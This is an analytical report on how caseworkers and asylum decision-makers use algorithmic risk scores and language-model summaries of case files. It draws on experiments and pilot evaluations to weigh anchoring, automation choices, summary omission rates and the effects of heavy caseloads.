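In Allegheny, screeners and supervisors see the score at different points in forming their judgments. Screeners have usually formed a view by the time they run the tool, while the supervisor receives the report, the screener's recommendation and the score together.

The usual argument for judging a case before seeing the score is that the score can anchor reviewers, keeping their later thinking too close to it. A judgement made without the score also adds separate evidence. But reviewers who judge first may defend what they have already decided, as the Douglas County teams often did when they saw the score after their first discussion.

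A further advantage of recording the first judgement is that the agency can measure how far the score moved it. Researchers call this the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

If a reviewer first estimates a risk of 10 percent, sees a model estimate of 30 percent and settles on 15 percent, the weight given to the model's estimate is 5 / 20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the reviewer ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means they adopted its estimate.

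In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors asked about 1,000 people to price all twelve apartments before they knew there was a model. When participants later saw the model's predictions, those who also saw its formula corrected its large errors about as well as those who did not. Pricing the apartments first may have made people look at them properly. But nobody in this experiment saw the prediction first, and the procedure differed from the earlier experiments in other ways, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether the order matters.

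A pilot for the same experiment suggests that first judgements may not stay independent of the model for long. Participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those who could see the simple formula began to give first estimates closer to the predictions they had not yet seen, presumably because they had learned the formula. A screener who has used a tool for years may similarly have picked up some of the tool's scoring patterns.

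Fogliato and colleagues compared the two orders in *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study in which 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer, but they rated the tool's advice as less useful.

Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before they accept an AI system's suggestion, including asking them to decide first. According to a summary by Vasconcelos and colleagues, these measures reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions but also reliance on correct ones. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

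In both studies, people became more sceptical of the AI system whether it was right or wrong. Whether that improves decisions depends on who is usually right when the person and the system disagree. Suppose a reviewer and a model disagree about 20 cases, and the model is right in 12 of them, but the reviewer can't tell which 12. A reviewer who sees the score first and follows it in three-quarters of the 20 cases will get 11 right on average (9 by following it and 2 by not). A reviewer who judges first and follows the score in only a quarter of them will average 9. If the model is right in only 8 of the 20, the first reviewer will average 9 and the second 11.

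Judging a case before seeing the score therefore seems most useful where reviewers often have important information that the model lacks, such as a new allegation. If the model is usually right when it and the reviewer disagree, the agency may lose more from reviewers relying too little on the score than it gains. The study of veterinary radiologists suggests that giving a provisional answer need not take much extra time, but ticking a finding on an X-ray is quicker than writing down reasons about a family.

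### Scores on request

A third option is to show the score only when the reviewer asks for it. The Colorado trial came fairly close to this, since teams could choose whether to consult the score. The danger is that reviewers who are confidently wrong won't ask.

*Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) compared people who decided when to see a model's prediction with people for whom a learned rule decided. In two experiments with 545 people in total, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent or identified what was in noisy images. Each person had 20 items and could see the model's prediction for at most 6 or 14 of them.

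| Task | Accuracy on request | Accuracy with the rule | Followed the prediction on request | Followed the prediction with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 83% | 82% | 96% | 85% |
| Images | 77% | 80% | 93% | 91% |

The rule improved accuracy for images (p = 0.025) but not for emails. With emails, people were also much less willing to follow a prediction they had not requested (p < 0.001). If they had followed every prediction the rule displayed, their accuracy would have been 85 percent instead of 82.

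People may dislike advice they didn't ask for, as the researchers suggest. But people who ask for a prediction are presumably less sure of their own answer, and would be more willing to follow the prediction however they received it. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The rule estimates the value of showing the prediction for each kind of case:

value of showing = error rate without the prediction − error rate with it

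Suppose reviewers get 20 percent of one kind of case wrong without the score and 15 percent wrong with it. The value of showing the score is 5 percentage points, so the agency should show it. For another kind of case, the error rate rises from 30 percent without the score to 32 percent with it. The value is then −2 points, so the agency should hide the score, even though these cases are harder.

Giacchetta and colleagues estimated the two error rates from earlier data, in which different people had judged the same items with and without help. In the email data, accuracy was about 79 percent when no predictions were shown, about 76 percent when all were shown, and about 81 percent when only those the rule selected were shown, with a limit of 30 percent. A simpler rule, which showed predictions for the items the model was least sure about, never did better than showing none. With images, predictions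 usually helped, and showing all of them raised accuracy from about 77 to 85 percent.

An agency would need similar data to train such a rule, including the right answer for each case. Those answers are hard to get in child protection, where many families receive no visit after the agency screens out a report about them.

### Automate, delegate or assist

If the law allows some decisions without a human reviewer, an agency can also choose which cases to automate. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied this choice in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, using an online task in which participants judged whether statements were true or false. Participants could search the web and, in some conditions, saw a probability from an AI fact-checker based on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

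Let *x* be the AI system's probability that a statement is true. The researchers assume that this probability is calibrated, so that 90 percent of the statements rated at 0.9 really are true. Following the system then gives the right answer with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). Let *V*(*x*) be the probability that a person who sees *x* gives the right answer. The best policy automates a case when

V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

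and otherwise gives it to a person. Suppose *x* is 0.95 and people who see this figure are right 90 percent of the time. Automation would be right 95 percent of the time, so it is better. If *x* is 0.6 and people are right 75 percent of the time, the case should go to a person.

The shape of *V* determines how much of the prediction to show. Suppose half of a group of statements have a probability of 0.5 and half have 0.9. The designer can show each statement's figure or only the group's average, 0.7. Separate figures are better if the average of *V*(0.5) and *V*(0.9) is higher than *V*(0.7), as it is when *V* bends upwards. If exact figures made people put in much less effort, *V* could bend downwards and a vaguer display would be better. The participants made less effort when the system was confident, but not enough to make a vaguer display better.

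The first stage of the experiment measured *V*, and the second tested five policies on new statements. *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024), the registered plan for the second stage, called for 2,000 participants, who would each judge eight statements under each policy.

When the system was confident about a statement, people who saw its prediction were less accurate than the prediction itself. The best policy therefore let the system classify those statements and gave the uncertain ones to people, along with its predictions. But people did about as well on the uncertain statements without the predictions, because a probability near 0.5 provides little information.

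The prediction was more useful when people had to decide every case. Participants then did significantly better with it than without it, because they also saw the confident predictions. Predictions reduced to three possible values worked about as well as the exact figures. An agency that must have a person decide every case therefore has a reason to show the score, and on this evidence a coarse display may be enough.

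People gave the predictions too little weight mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Distrust of the AI system contributed very little. If the same is true of professional reviewers, reasons meant to build trust in a score would address the wrong problem. The earlier radiology experiment suggested a different explanation, that radiologists underweighted the predictions themselves, but it led to a similar recommendation. Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar conclude that unless someone can correct radiologists' errors in using predictions, each case should go either to a radiologist or to the AI system, and rarely to a radiologist with the system's help.

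The main doubt about applying the fact-checking results to risk scores is that the reviewer and the model may rely on overlapping information. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* argues that this assumption typically fails when the person and the AI system draw on the same information. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but their method predicted each policy's accuracy to within 1.6 percentage points. However, overlap was low in their experiment, where the correlation between people's own assessments and the system's was 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. A screener who has just read the records behind a score probably has much more information in common with the model.

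The best division of work also changes as models improve. The researchers estimated what would happen if they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model. The best policy would still send some statements to people, but far fewer, and it would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. Fact-checkers and AI systems can consult much the same public sources, so people have less to add when the system improves. But a better child protection model would still lack information from a phone call that isn't included in its inputs.

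Moehring, one of the researchers, suggests in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that developers could train AI systems to focus on information that people are not already using. For a child protection agency, that would mean a score based on the records that screeners are least likely to have time to read.

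## Case summaries or the full record

Screeners who have no time to read a long file can be given a risk score built from its records or a shorter version of the file. Colorado's risk score was an extreme form of shortening, since it reduced a family's history to one number. A written summary keeps more detail and takes only a minute or two to read, but its author, whether a person or a program, decides in advance which facts matter. Reviewers with the full record can decide that for themselves, but they may run out of time before reaching the relevant page.

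A reviewer can miss a decisive fact because the case summary omits it, or because they stop reading the full record before reaching it. An agency choosing between the two formats needs to know how often each happens with its own files.

### More information and more confidence

Two old experiments suggest that experts may lose little by reading less. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp divided a fairly ordinary person's case file into four sections, each covering a period of their life. Thirty-two judges with varying experience read the sections in order. After each one, they answered 25 questions about the person's personality, to which Oskamp knew the answers. The judges became much more confident as they read but hardly more accurate, according to *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published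 for intelligence analysts.

In *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a talk to investment researchers, Slovic (1973) described a similar result with eight experienced horse-race handicappers, who predict the order in which horses will finish. Each handicapper saw a list of 88 facts about a horse and its past races, such as the jockey's record, and chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 he would most want. He then ranked the top five horses in each of 40 past races four times, first with his 5 facts and then with 10, 20 and 40, and stated his confidence each time.

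Average accuracy was the same however many facts the handicappers had. With more facts, three got worse, two got better and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident. Their confidence roughly matched their accuracy with five facts, but with more they were overconfident. They also became less consistent. Handicappers who judged the same race twice changed their rankings more when they had more facts, according to an extract from the talk that Big Al (2020) posted in the blog entry *Study of Horse Handicappers*.

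In three later studies, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie also found that extra information raised confidence more than accuracy (*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, 2008). They suggest that people don't allow for their own limited ability to use what they read.

These experiments are good evidence that people's confidence is a poor guide to how well they have understood a file, so an agency shouldn't choose between summaries and full records by asking reviewers which made them feel more confident.

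Slovic's and Oskamp's experiments are much weaker evidence that a short summary is as good as the file. Slovic's handicappers chose their own five facts, so they had already ranked everything added later as less useful. A caseworker does not choose what goes into an automatic summary. The handicappers also had the same kinds of facts about every horse, whereas the decisive fact in a case file may be one that nobody would have thought to list, such as a neighbour's remark that a violent uncle has moved back in. The file Oskamp's judges read may have contained little that was relevant to the questions. Both experiments also varied the amount of information, not the time available to read it, so they provide little evidence about a screener who has six minutes.

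The CIA chapter accepts that more information sometimes helps. It separates questions with agreed rules, such as whether a military division is ready for combat, from questions where analysts must rely on their own theory of how events unfold. Accuracy on the first kind depends mainly on having complete and correct data. Deciding whether an allegation meets the legal definition of abuse seems closer to this kind, and one missing detail can change the answer. Predicting how a family will fare over two years seems closer to the second. A screener may therefore need the full text of the allegation but may lose little by reading a summary of the history.

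A reviewer who searches a file with a question in mind may do better than one who reads from page one until time runs out. The chapter cites research in which medical students who emphasized collecting information thoroughly were below average at diagnosis, apparently because forming hypotheses early makes the search more efficient.

### How a summary selects

Agencies can shorten a file in several ways, which differ in who decides what matters:

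| Method | Who decides what matters | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted fields | The designers of the database | Anything without a field, such as a worried remark in a call note |
| Fixed template | The people who wrote the headings | Facts that fit no heading |
| Language-model summary | The model, following a written instruction | Hard to predict |

Software that extracts fields copies items such as a date of birth or the number of earlier reports, so it rarely introduces new errors. If it fills in a template, an empty heading also alerts the reader to a gap. A language model writes new sentences, and nothing marks what it left out. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law website, the UK Home Office's asylum tools "create new text" for the decision-maker to consider and do more than index or organise the source.

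A summary tool can exclude parts of the record before its model writes anything. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, tested a tool that Epic, the company behind the sepsis model, built into its hospital records software. The tool accepted only hospital discharge summaries, emergency department notes and outpatient notes. Its input and output together could not exceed 8,192 tokens (the units of text that language models process), or roughly 6,000 English words. One physician complained that this limit restricted the summary to two notes.

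The model then used one fixed instruction at every site, although emergency doctors and family doctors look for different things. A fact could be missing from the summary because it was in the wrong kind of document, because there was no room for it, or because the model omitted it, and the summary would look the same in each case.

### Errors that a reviewer can and cannot see

Consider an invented entry in a child protection file. On 3 March 2025, a school nurse saw a bruise on a boy's upper arm. His mother said he had fallen from a bunk bed, and the boy would not say what had happened. A summary could go wrong in at least four ways:

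| Error | Text of the summary | What the reviewer must do to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The boy said he fell from a bunk bed. | Look up the boy's account |
| Lost date | A school nurse has seen a bruise on the boy's arm. | Look up the date |
| Change of emphasis | The boy had a minor bruise, which his mother explained. | Compare the wording with the nurse's note |
| Omission | (The bruise does not appear.) | Read the whole file |

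All of these occur in real summaries. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, found one that included invented follow-up appointments with two specialist departments. Another presented the plan from partway through a visit as the final one, although the doctors had since decided the patient was safe to go home. Long histories seem to make such mistakes more likely. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), two clinicians checked generated summaries and found that the remaining problems mainly involved rare illnesses and the order of events.

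A single word can change the emphasis of a summary. A physician in Kahl and colleagues' study reported that a patient's narrowed heart valve was described as "severe" in a cardiology note but "moderate" in the summary. The paper's discussion appears to reverse the two words, but either error could affect treatment.

Omissions are the hardest of these errors to catch, because the summary contains no sentence for the reviewer to check against the record. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) set out to measure how many important facts were missing from summaries of hospital stays. A full count was impractical because clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences for each stay. A nurse or screener in the middle of a shift doesn't have time to read that much.

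### Error rates in patient summaries

Studies of patient records give some idea of how common these errors are, but each counts them differently:

| Study | Model | Omissions | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4, June 2023 version | 47% of 100 summaries | 42% of 100 summaries |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo, June 2023 version | 50% of 100 summaries | 64% of 100 summaries |
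| Kahl and colleagues | GPT-4, March 2023 version, tested in August and September 2024 | 46 comments on 147 summaries | 5 comments on 147 summaries |
| Lin and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a 2026 study | 5.6 per summary on average | Not measured |

In the study by Williams and colleagues, each summary condensed a single emergency note of about 800 words, so the length of the file doesn't explain the omissions. The summaries typically left out examination findings, scans and symptoms, including a patient's possible painkiller overdose. The rate of invented facts is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. Of the 48 facts that GPT-4 invented, 15 filled gaps where identifying details had been removed from the researchers' data, and a working hospital record would not have those gaps.

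Most of the errors were minor. GPT-4's omissions averaged 0.67 on a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7, and its invented facts averaged 0.42. But one summary attributed a patient's symptoms to a stroke when the diagnosis was migraine, and another left out that staff had activated the emergency response for a suspected stroke. These are the errors a reviewer most needs to know about, and they would be easy to overlook in a list of typical errors.

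In Kahl and colleagues' study, ten physicians used the tool and wrote comments, so the counts reflect what they noticed and chose to mention, not an error rate. Forty-six comments concerned missing information and only 5 concerned invented or wrong information, which is striking because omissions should be harder to notice. Some facts were missing because the notes didn't fit in the model's input. This should mostly stop happening with newer models, which accept much more text (400,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, according to the paper). The input limit would not explain why facts were missing from notes the model had summarised.

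Summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much later model than GPT-4, still seem to omit important information. Lin and colleagues used software to pick the ten sentences from each patient's notes that seemed most important and were absent from the summary. Two clinicians then judged whether each was a meaningful omission. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary, and both confirmed 2.8. Both agreed on at least one omission in 24 of the 25 hospital stays.

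The true number could be higher, since the clinicians saw only ten candidates per summary. It could also be lower, because every candidate came with a short explanation written by a language model, which may have made the candidate seem more important. The researchers also included no unimportant sentences to check whether the clinicians would reject them.

The two clinicians also disagreed on 70 of the 141 sentences that at least one of them called an omission, so an omission rate depends partly on who judges what was omitted. Researchers often measure agreement between reviewers with an F1 score, which is 1 when two people pick exactly the same items and 0 when they share none. The score here is 0.67. *CARE* (2026), a paper on a safety check for medical summaries, reports 0.85 between clinicians for one set of hospital summaries and 0.72 for a set of consultations.

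Rates per sentence look much lower than rates per summary, although they may describe summaries of similar quality. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues that found an omission rate of 3.45 percent and a hallucination rate of 1.47 percent across 18 experimental configurations. If a note has 30 relevant sentences and a summary omits each with a probability of 3.45 percent, independently of the others, the chance that it omits at least one is

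1 − (1 − 0.0345)^30 = 65 percent

An agency that buys a summary tool should ask what the supplier's percentage is a percentage of.

Social work notes may be harder to summarise than hospital notes because they contain conflicting accounts from relatives, teachers and neighbours, and the weight of a statement often depends on who made it and why. The hospital figures are therefore at best a rough guide, and newer models may do better than the ones in these studies. An agency would need error rates for its own files and the version of the tool it uses.

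### The Home Office pilots

UK asylum decision-makers work from interview transcripts that can exceed 50 pages. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots of a tool that summarises these transcripts. In the first pilot (May and June 2024), 60 decision-makers had the summaries and 15 did not. In the second (September and October), 45 had them and 15 did not. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

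| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the transcript | 23 minutes less per case (32%) |
| Summaries that specialists removed as inaccurate or incomplete | 9% |
| Users not fully confident in the summaries | 23% |
| Users who said the summary helped them understand the case quickly | 77% |
| Users who said it gave the right amount of information | 42% |
| Share of sampled decisions that passed a quality check | Similar with and without the tool |

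The evaluation describes the tool's model only as a large language model. *Automating the hostile environment*, a page by the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, identifies it as ChatGPT-4.

Technical specialists read every summary before the pilot used it and rejected 9 percent. Decision-makers never saw the rejected summaries, so the pilot can't show whether they would have noticed the faults. The saving of 23 minutes also doesn't include the specialists' time. If the Home Office dropped this check to save money, about one summary in eleven would reach decision-makers with a known type of fault, plus any faults the specialists had missed. The evaluation doesn't separate summaries with wrong information from those with missing information, which matters because decision-makers could catch some of the wrong information themselves.

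The 23 percent confidence figure probably represents six users, since the first survey had only 26 replies. The second had only six replies, and the Home Office left them out. Even a larger survey would have measured confidence rather than accuracy, and the handicappers' confidence grew without a matching gain in accuracy.

The finding on decision quality is reassuring but weak. The evaluation doesn't give the number of decisions sampled, so a moderate difference between the groups could easily have gone unnoticed. It is also unclear how a quality check would reveal that the summary had left out a fact, because a checker who reads the decision and the summary, but not the whole transcript, would miss the same fact as the decision-maker.

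Interviewees said the summary did not influence their decisions because it replaced no stage of the process. This seems inconsistent with the time saved, since users who spent 23 minutes less on the transcript presumably read parts of it faster or not at all. But they may only have saved time on rereading, as several described the summary as a refresher when they returned to a case. Logs of which pages they opened could have shown which explanation was right, but the evaluation relied on what participants reported.

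The Home Office also did not measure how many relevant facts the summaries left out, or whether errors varied between groups of applicants. The pilots were too small to measure that variation. Open Rights Group argues in a 2026 policy paper that summaries of interviews with people whose first language is not English carry a greater risk of misinterpretation. This is plausible, since a small difference in an interpreter's wording can look like a contradiction once a model has condensed it.

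In a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, a Home Office minister still described the tool as one that the department had piloted (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). In another answer, the Home Office confirmed that it had not yet rolled out the tool operationally.

### When a summary misses less

An invented example shows when a summary with a known omission rate is better than a hurried reading. Reviewers have 12 minutes per case, the average discussion time in Douglas County, and read one page a minute. Each file contains one decisive fact, which is equally likely to be on any page, and reviewers recognise it if they reach it. The summary takes two minutes to read and omits that fact in 20 percent of cases.

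Let *T* be the minutes available, *L* the length of the file in pages, and *o* the summary's omission rate. When the file is too long to finish, a reviewer who reads only the file misses the fact with probability 1 − *T* / *L*. A reviewer who reads only the summary misses it with probability *o*. The summary is better when

o < 1 − T / L, which is the same as L > T / (1 − o)

With these numbers the break-even length is 12 / 0.8, or 15 pages. The table shows how many decisive facts reviewers would miss in 100 cases:

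| Length of file | 12 minutes on the file | Summary only | Summary, then 10 minutes on the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 15 pages | 20 | 20 | 7 |
| 30 pages | 60 | 20 | 13 |
| 60 pages | 80 | 20 | 17 |

Reviewers don't need a summary of a short file. For a 60-page file, even a mediocre summary is much better than reading only the first 12 pages. If the summary omitted half of the decisive facts, the file length above which it is the better option would rise to 24 pages.

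Assuming that the decisive fact is equally likely to be on any page favours the summary. Experienced reviewers know where to look, and may go straight to the latest report or the doctor's letter. Suppose they read 12 pages of a 60-page file. If those pages contain the decisive fact in 70 of 100 cases, reviewers miss it in 30, which is still more than they would miss with the summary. They would miss fewer than with the summary if they chose pages that contained the fact in 85 cases, leaving 15 missed.

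The omission rate also has to be measured on decisive facts. A model might mention every injury but omit a remark that contradicts a parent's explanation of one of them. Its average omission rate across all facts could then be low, and the agency would set the break-even point too low. The example also doesn't count facts the model invents, which a reviewer who reads only the file would never see.

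Reading the summary first and then part of the file does at least as well as reading either alone at every length in the table. This depends on reviewers reading past the summary. The summary takes two minutes, and some reviewers may stop there because they feel they already know the case. Managers may also see how short the summary is and assign more cases, which would leave reviewers with the results in the third column.

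The asylum pilots look different from this example. The tool saved decision-makers 23 minutes per transcript, or 32 percent, which implies that they spent about 72 minutes on each one without it and so probably read most of it. Someone who has time to finish the file can only miss more by relying on the summary alone. A summary could still help such a reader find their way around the transcript or remember it a week later.

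### Links to source passages

The most obvious remedy is to link each sentence of a summary to the passage it came from. In the table of errors above, a link to the nurse's note would let a reviewer catch the invented statement, the missing date and the word "minor" in a few seconds. Links would also save time. Some users in the Home Office pilots said they saved little time because the summary did not show where in the transcript to find the information. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple.

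Links are much less useful for finding omissions, because a fact missing from the summary has no sentence to link from. They may help indirectly if a reviewer who opens the nurse's note also reads the entry below it. But many links can make a summary look more thoroughly checked than it is.

Agencies could also use the links to show reviewers which parts of the full record the summary did not use. The software would grey out every passage the summary used, so a reviewer with ten spare minutes could spend them on the rest. In a long file, most of the text would remain, but the reviewer would avoid reading the same facts twice. This would need testing, because a model can link to a passage and still leave out the most important part of it.

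### Items that reviewers always see in the original

An agency can require some items to appear in full, outside the summary. A screener might see the current allegation and the most recent investigator's conclusion, while an asylum decision-maker might see the applicant's own answers about what they fear on return. The model can't omit or reword these items, and the time needed to read them is predictable.

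The list has the same weakness as a template, since someone has to decide in advance what belongs on it. But it is the same for every case, and outsiders can read and criticise it more easily than a language model's judgement. An agency could base the list on cases that went wrong, noting what kind of document contained the fact that should have changed each decision. Different reviewers would need different lists, for the same reason that one fixed instruction served emergency doctors and family doctors poorly.

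In asylum cases, applicants could also check the summary, because they know what they said. Someone who described a threat in the interview would quickly notice if the summary left it out, while the decision-maker would have to read 50 pages to find the omission. Applicants can't do this at present because they do not learn when decision-makers use the tools, according to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*. Showing them the summary would take time and often require an interpreter, but it might find more omissions per hour than any other method.

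### Software that looks for omissions

Lin and colleagues designed their software to flag omissions from a summary before a clinician reads it. They trained it on 3,500 past hospital stays that doctors had summarized themselves. The software learned to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would cover in a summary. For a new patient, it ranks all the sentences and keeps the top 100. A language model then checks whether the new summary covers each one, and the software lists any that are missing.

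The check took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary. At least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of its suggestions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a language model that ranked the sentences without this training. But 44 percent of its suggestions were confirmed by neither clinician, so users would still have to read false alarms.

A short list of candidate sentences lets a reviewer see what a summary left out, which links can't do. But the software learns which sentences are important from what doctors included in past summaries. If they routinely left out a kind of symptom, it will tend to rank that symptom low. This would be a bigger problem in child protection, where past summaries may come from screeners who had no time to read the history. The top 100 sentences also held, on average, only about half of those that the doctors' summaries reflected, and the software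 never checks sentences ranked lower.

### Sampled full readings

None of these remedies measures the omission rate needed for the break-even calculation. To estimate it, an agency would have someone read a random sample of case files in full, including cases closed without action. The reader would have enough time to list the decisive facts in each file before seeing the summary, then check which ones the summary left out. Because clinicians disagree about what counts as an omission, a second reader should probably read at least some of the same files.

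Reading one case in 20 in full adds a moderate amount of time. If a full reading takes 72 minutes, as it seems to have done in the asylum pilots, the average increase is 3.6 minutes per case, about a sixth of the 23 minutes that the tool saved.

The sample does not have to be very large either. If readers find that the summaries omitted 20 of 100 decisive facts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 28 percent. In the invented example, that range puts the break-even length between 14 and 17 pages, so the agency would know whether to use the summary or the full record for almost all of its files. It would need a larger sample to compare groups of applicants or kinds of allegation, and a new sample whenever the supplier changed the model.

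## How heavy caseloads change the use of scores

Agencies often adopt risk scores because their staff have more cases than they can handle well. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes how US child protection agencies with limited resources, heavy workloads and high staff turnover turned to algorithms to "do more with less".

A heavy caseload could change how reviewers use a score in at least three ways. They might defer to the score because following it is the quickest way to finish a case. They might ignore it as one more item on the screen, much as clinicians accept fewer reminders when they receive more of them per visit. Or they might use it to finish the clear cases quickly and leave more time for the hard ones.

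| Prediction | Effect of the score on decisions as the office gets busier | Time per case as the office gets busier |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers defer | Grows, even where the score is wrong | Falls for all cases |
| Reviewers ignore the score | Shrinks | Falls for all cases |
| Reviewers move their effort | Grows mainly in clear cases | Falls for clear cases, holds or rises for hard ones |

An agency could test these predictions by showing the score for a random half of its cases on both busy and quiet days. Suppose that on quiet days teams investigate 50 percent of high-scoring reports without the score and 54 percent with it, while on busy days they investigate 45 and 60 percent. The score's effect grows from 4 to 15 percentage points, so busy teams are not ignoring it. But they could be deferring to it or using it to save time for other cases. To tell which, the agency would need to know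 how long teams spent on each report and what later happened to the children. If the teams were deferring, they would also close more reports that had a low score but contained a serious allegation.

In the Colorado trial, nearly all of the benefit came from complex reports, which fits the third prediction. But Grimon and Mills compared teams with and without the score, and that comparison doesn't show whether busy teams used the score differently from less busy ones.

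### A customer queue in the laboratory

In *Algorithm Reliance, Fast and Slow*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider varied the workload directly. About 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, and they recommended jokes to simulated customers. For each customer, a participant saw ratings of four jokes and chose one of eight others. Some participants had no algorithm, some had a good one and some had a worse one. Those with an algorithm could click a button to select its suggestion.

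Participants worked through five rounds of five minutes and earned money both for well-liked jokes and for short waits. Under the high load, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average, or about 37 in a round. Someone who took 12 seconds per customer would serve 25 and earn nothing for the 12 or so left in the queue.

*Algorithm Reliance* reports that participants were more willing to use the algorithm's advice when the load was high and when the algorithm was better. They made better recommendations with the better algorithm than people with no algorithm did, and slightly worse ones with the worse algorithm. This supports the first prediction and suggests that a busy office could do worse with a poor score than with no score.

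Participants with algorithmic advice served customers faster than those without it only when the load was high and they had the better algorithm. In the other conditions, they used the advice but still spent time deciding whether to use it, although they would have earned more by working faster. A screener who reads the whole file and then considers the score would likewise use the score without working faster.

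The result is harder to apply to casework because part of what looks like a response to pressure may be a response to practice. An earlier version of the study, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), found that the effect of load grew over time, because participants with more customers had more experience of the algorithm and more feedback about it. Participants saw what they had earned after each joke. A child protection screener may wait two years for feedback or never get any, and so would face the pressure of a heavy caseload without learning much about the algorithm.

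The algorithm also used the same four ratings that participants saw, so they gave up little information by deferring to a good algorithm. A reviewer who has heard the caller's allegation has information that the score may lack, and deferring could leave it out of the decision. The experiment is also a poor test of the third prediction, because no customer was clearly a hard case that deserved extra time.

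### Morning and afternoon sessions in one county

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports evidence from working caseworkers in a large county in the western United States. Vaithianathan helped develop the Allegheny tool. The county's score, like Colorado's, runs from 1 to 20, predicts removal from home and leaves out the current report. The screen also shows one of five labels, from very low to very high risk.

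A supervisor and up to three caseworkers meet for an hour and discuss up to four reports, so they have about 15 minutes for each. From December 2021, teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones because of a limitation in the county's software. The data cover about 130,000 observations from October 2020 to September 2023, each for one child on one report.

The paper's main findings are that teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk reports, made much the same decisions about high-risk ones, and changed their decisions less as time went on. If these findings are right, they fit neither of the first two predictions well, because teams that deferred to the score would also have investigated more high-scoring reports, and teams that ignored it would not have changed their decisions at all. Investigating fewer low-risk reports could free time for other reports,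 though the paper has no data on how long teams spent on each one.

However, the findings are less secure than the size of the dataset suggests. The main regression on screening decisions uses 6,845 observations, not 130,000. It also compares reports for which teams used the score with reports for which they did not, and the county encouraged teams to consult it without requiring them to. Teams may have opened it for particular kinds of report. Its coefficients give these changes in the share of reports that teams screened in:

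| Risk label | Change with the score, unadjusted (percentage points) | Change after adjustment for supervisor, date and case details (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| Low | −14.1 | −9.1 |
| Medium | −14.7 | −8.6 |
| High | −0.9 | −4.2 |
| Very high | +2.5 | −1.7 |

The drop is in the low and medium groups, with hardly any in the very low group. After adjustment, the low and medium groups differ from the very low group only at the 10 percent significance level. In this sample, teams that did not use the score screened in 54 percent of children with a very low score and 38 percent of those with a very high one. As in Colorado, many of the high-scoring children may already have had an open case.

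A second regression, in the appendix, uses 22,792 observations and compares reports by whether the score was available instead of whether the team used it. After adjustment, it shows a drop of about 4 points for low-risk reports and a rise of about 5 points for those labelled high-risk. Decisions about high-risk reports may therefore not have stayed the same.

The paper also reports that teams with the score sent fewer low-risk families to a formal investigation and more to a lighter form of assessment. The fall in formal investigations for this group is 16 points before adjustment, but only about 1 point after full adjustment.

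### Whether morning and afternoon cases are comparable

Morning and afternoon reports had nearly the same average score, 11 out of 20. About 30 percent of afternoon reports were in the very low group, compared with 27 percent of morning reports. Medical staff made 18 percent of afternoon reports and 15 percent of morning ones. These differences are small, and researchers can adjust for them.

A bigger problem is that after the launch, morning teams screened in 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent. If the score were the only difference between the sessions, it would have increased investigations by 11 percentage points, the opposite of the paper's main finding. But morning teams may have been stricter or received more urgent reports from the night before, or afternoon teams may have been tired. On quieter days, the county also moved reports that a morning team had not reached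 to an afternoon or next-day session, so afternoon teams may have had more reports that someone had decided could wait.

The usual remedy is a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the gap that existed before the launch:

effect of the score = gap after launch − gap before launch

If morning teams had screened in 15 points more than afternoon teams before anyone had the score, the effect would be 11 − 15, a fall of 4 points. If the earlier gap had been 5 points, the effect would be a rise of 6. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would subtract the earlier gap. But according to the paper's limitations section, the researchers could not make that estimate because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning sessions from afternoon ones before the launch. Without the earlier gap, there is no way to know which calculation is closer to the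 truth.

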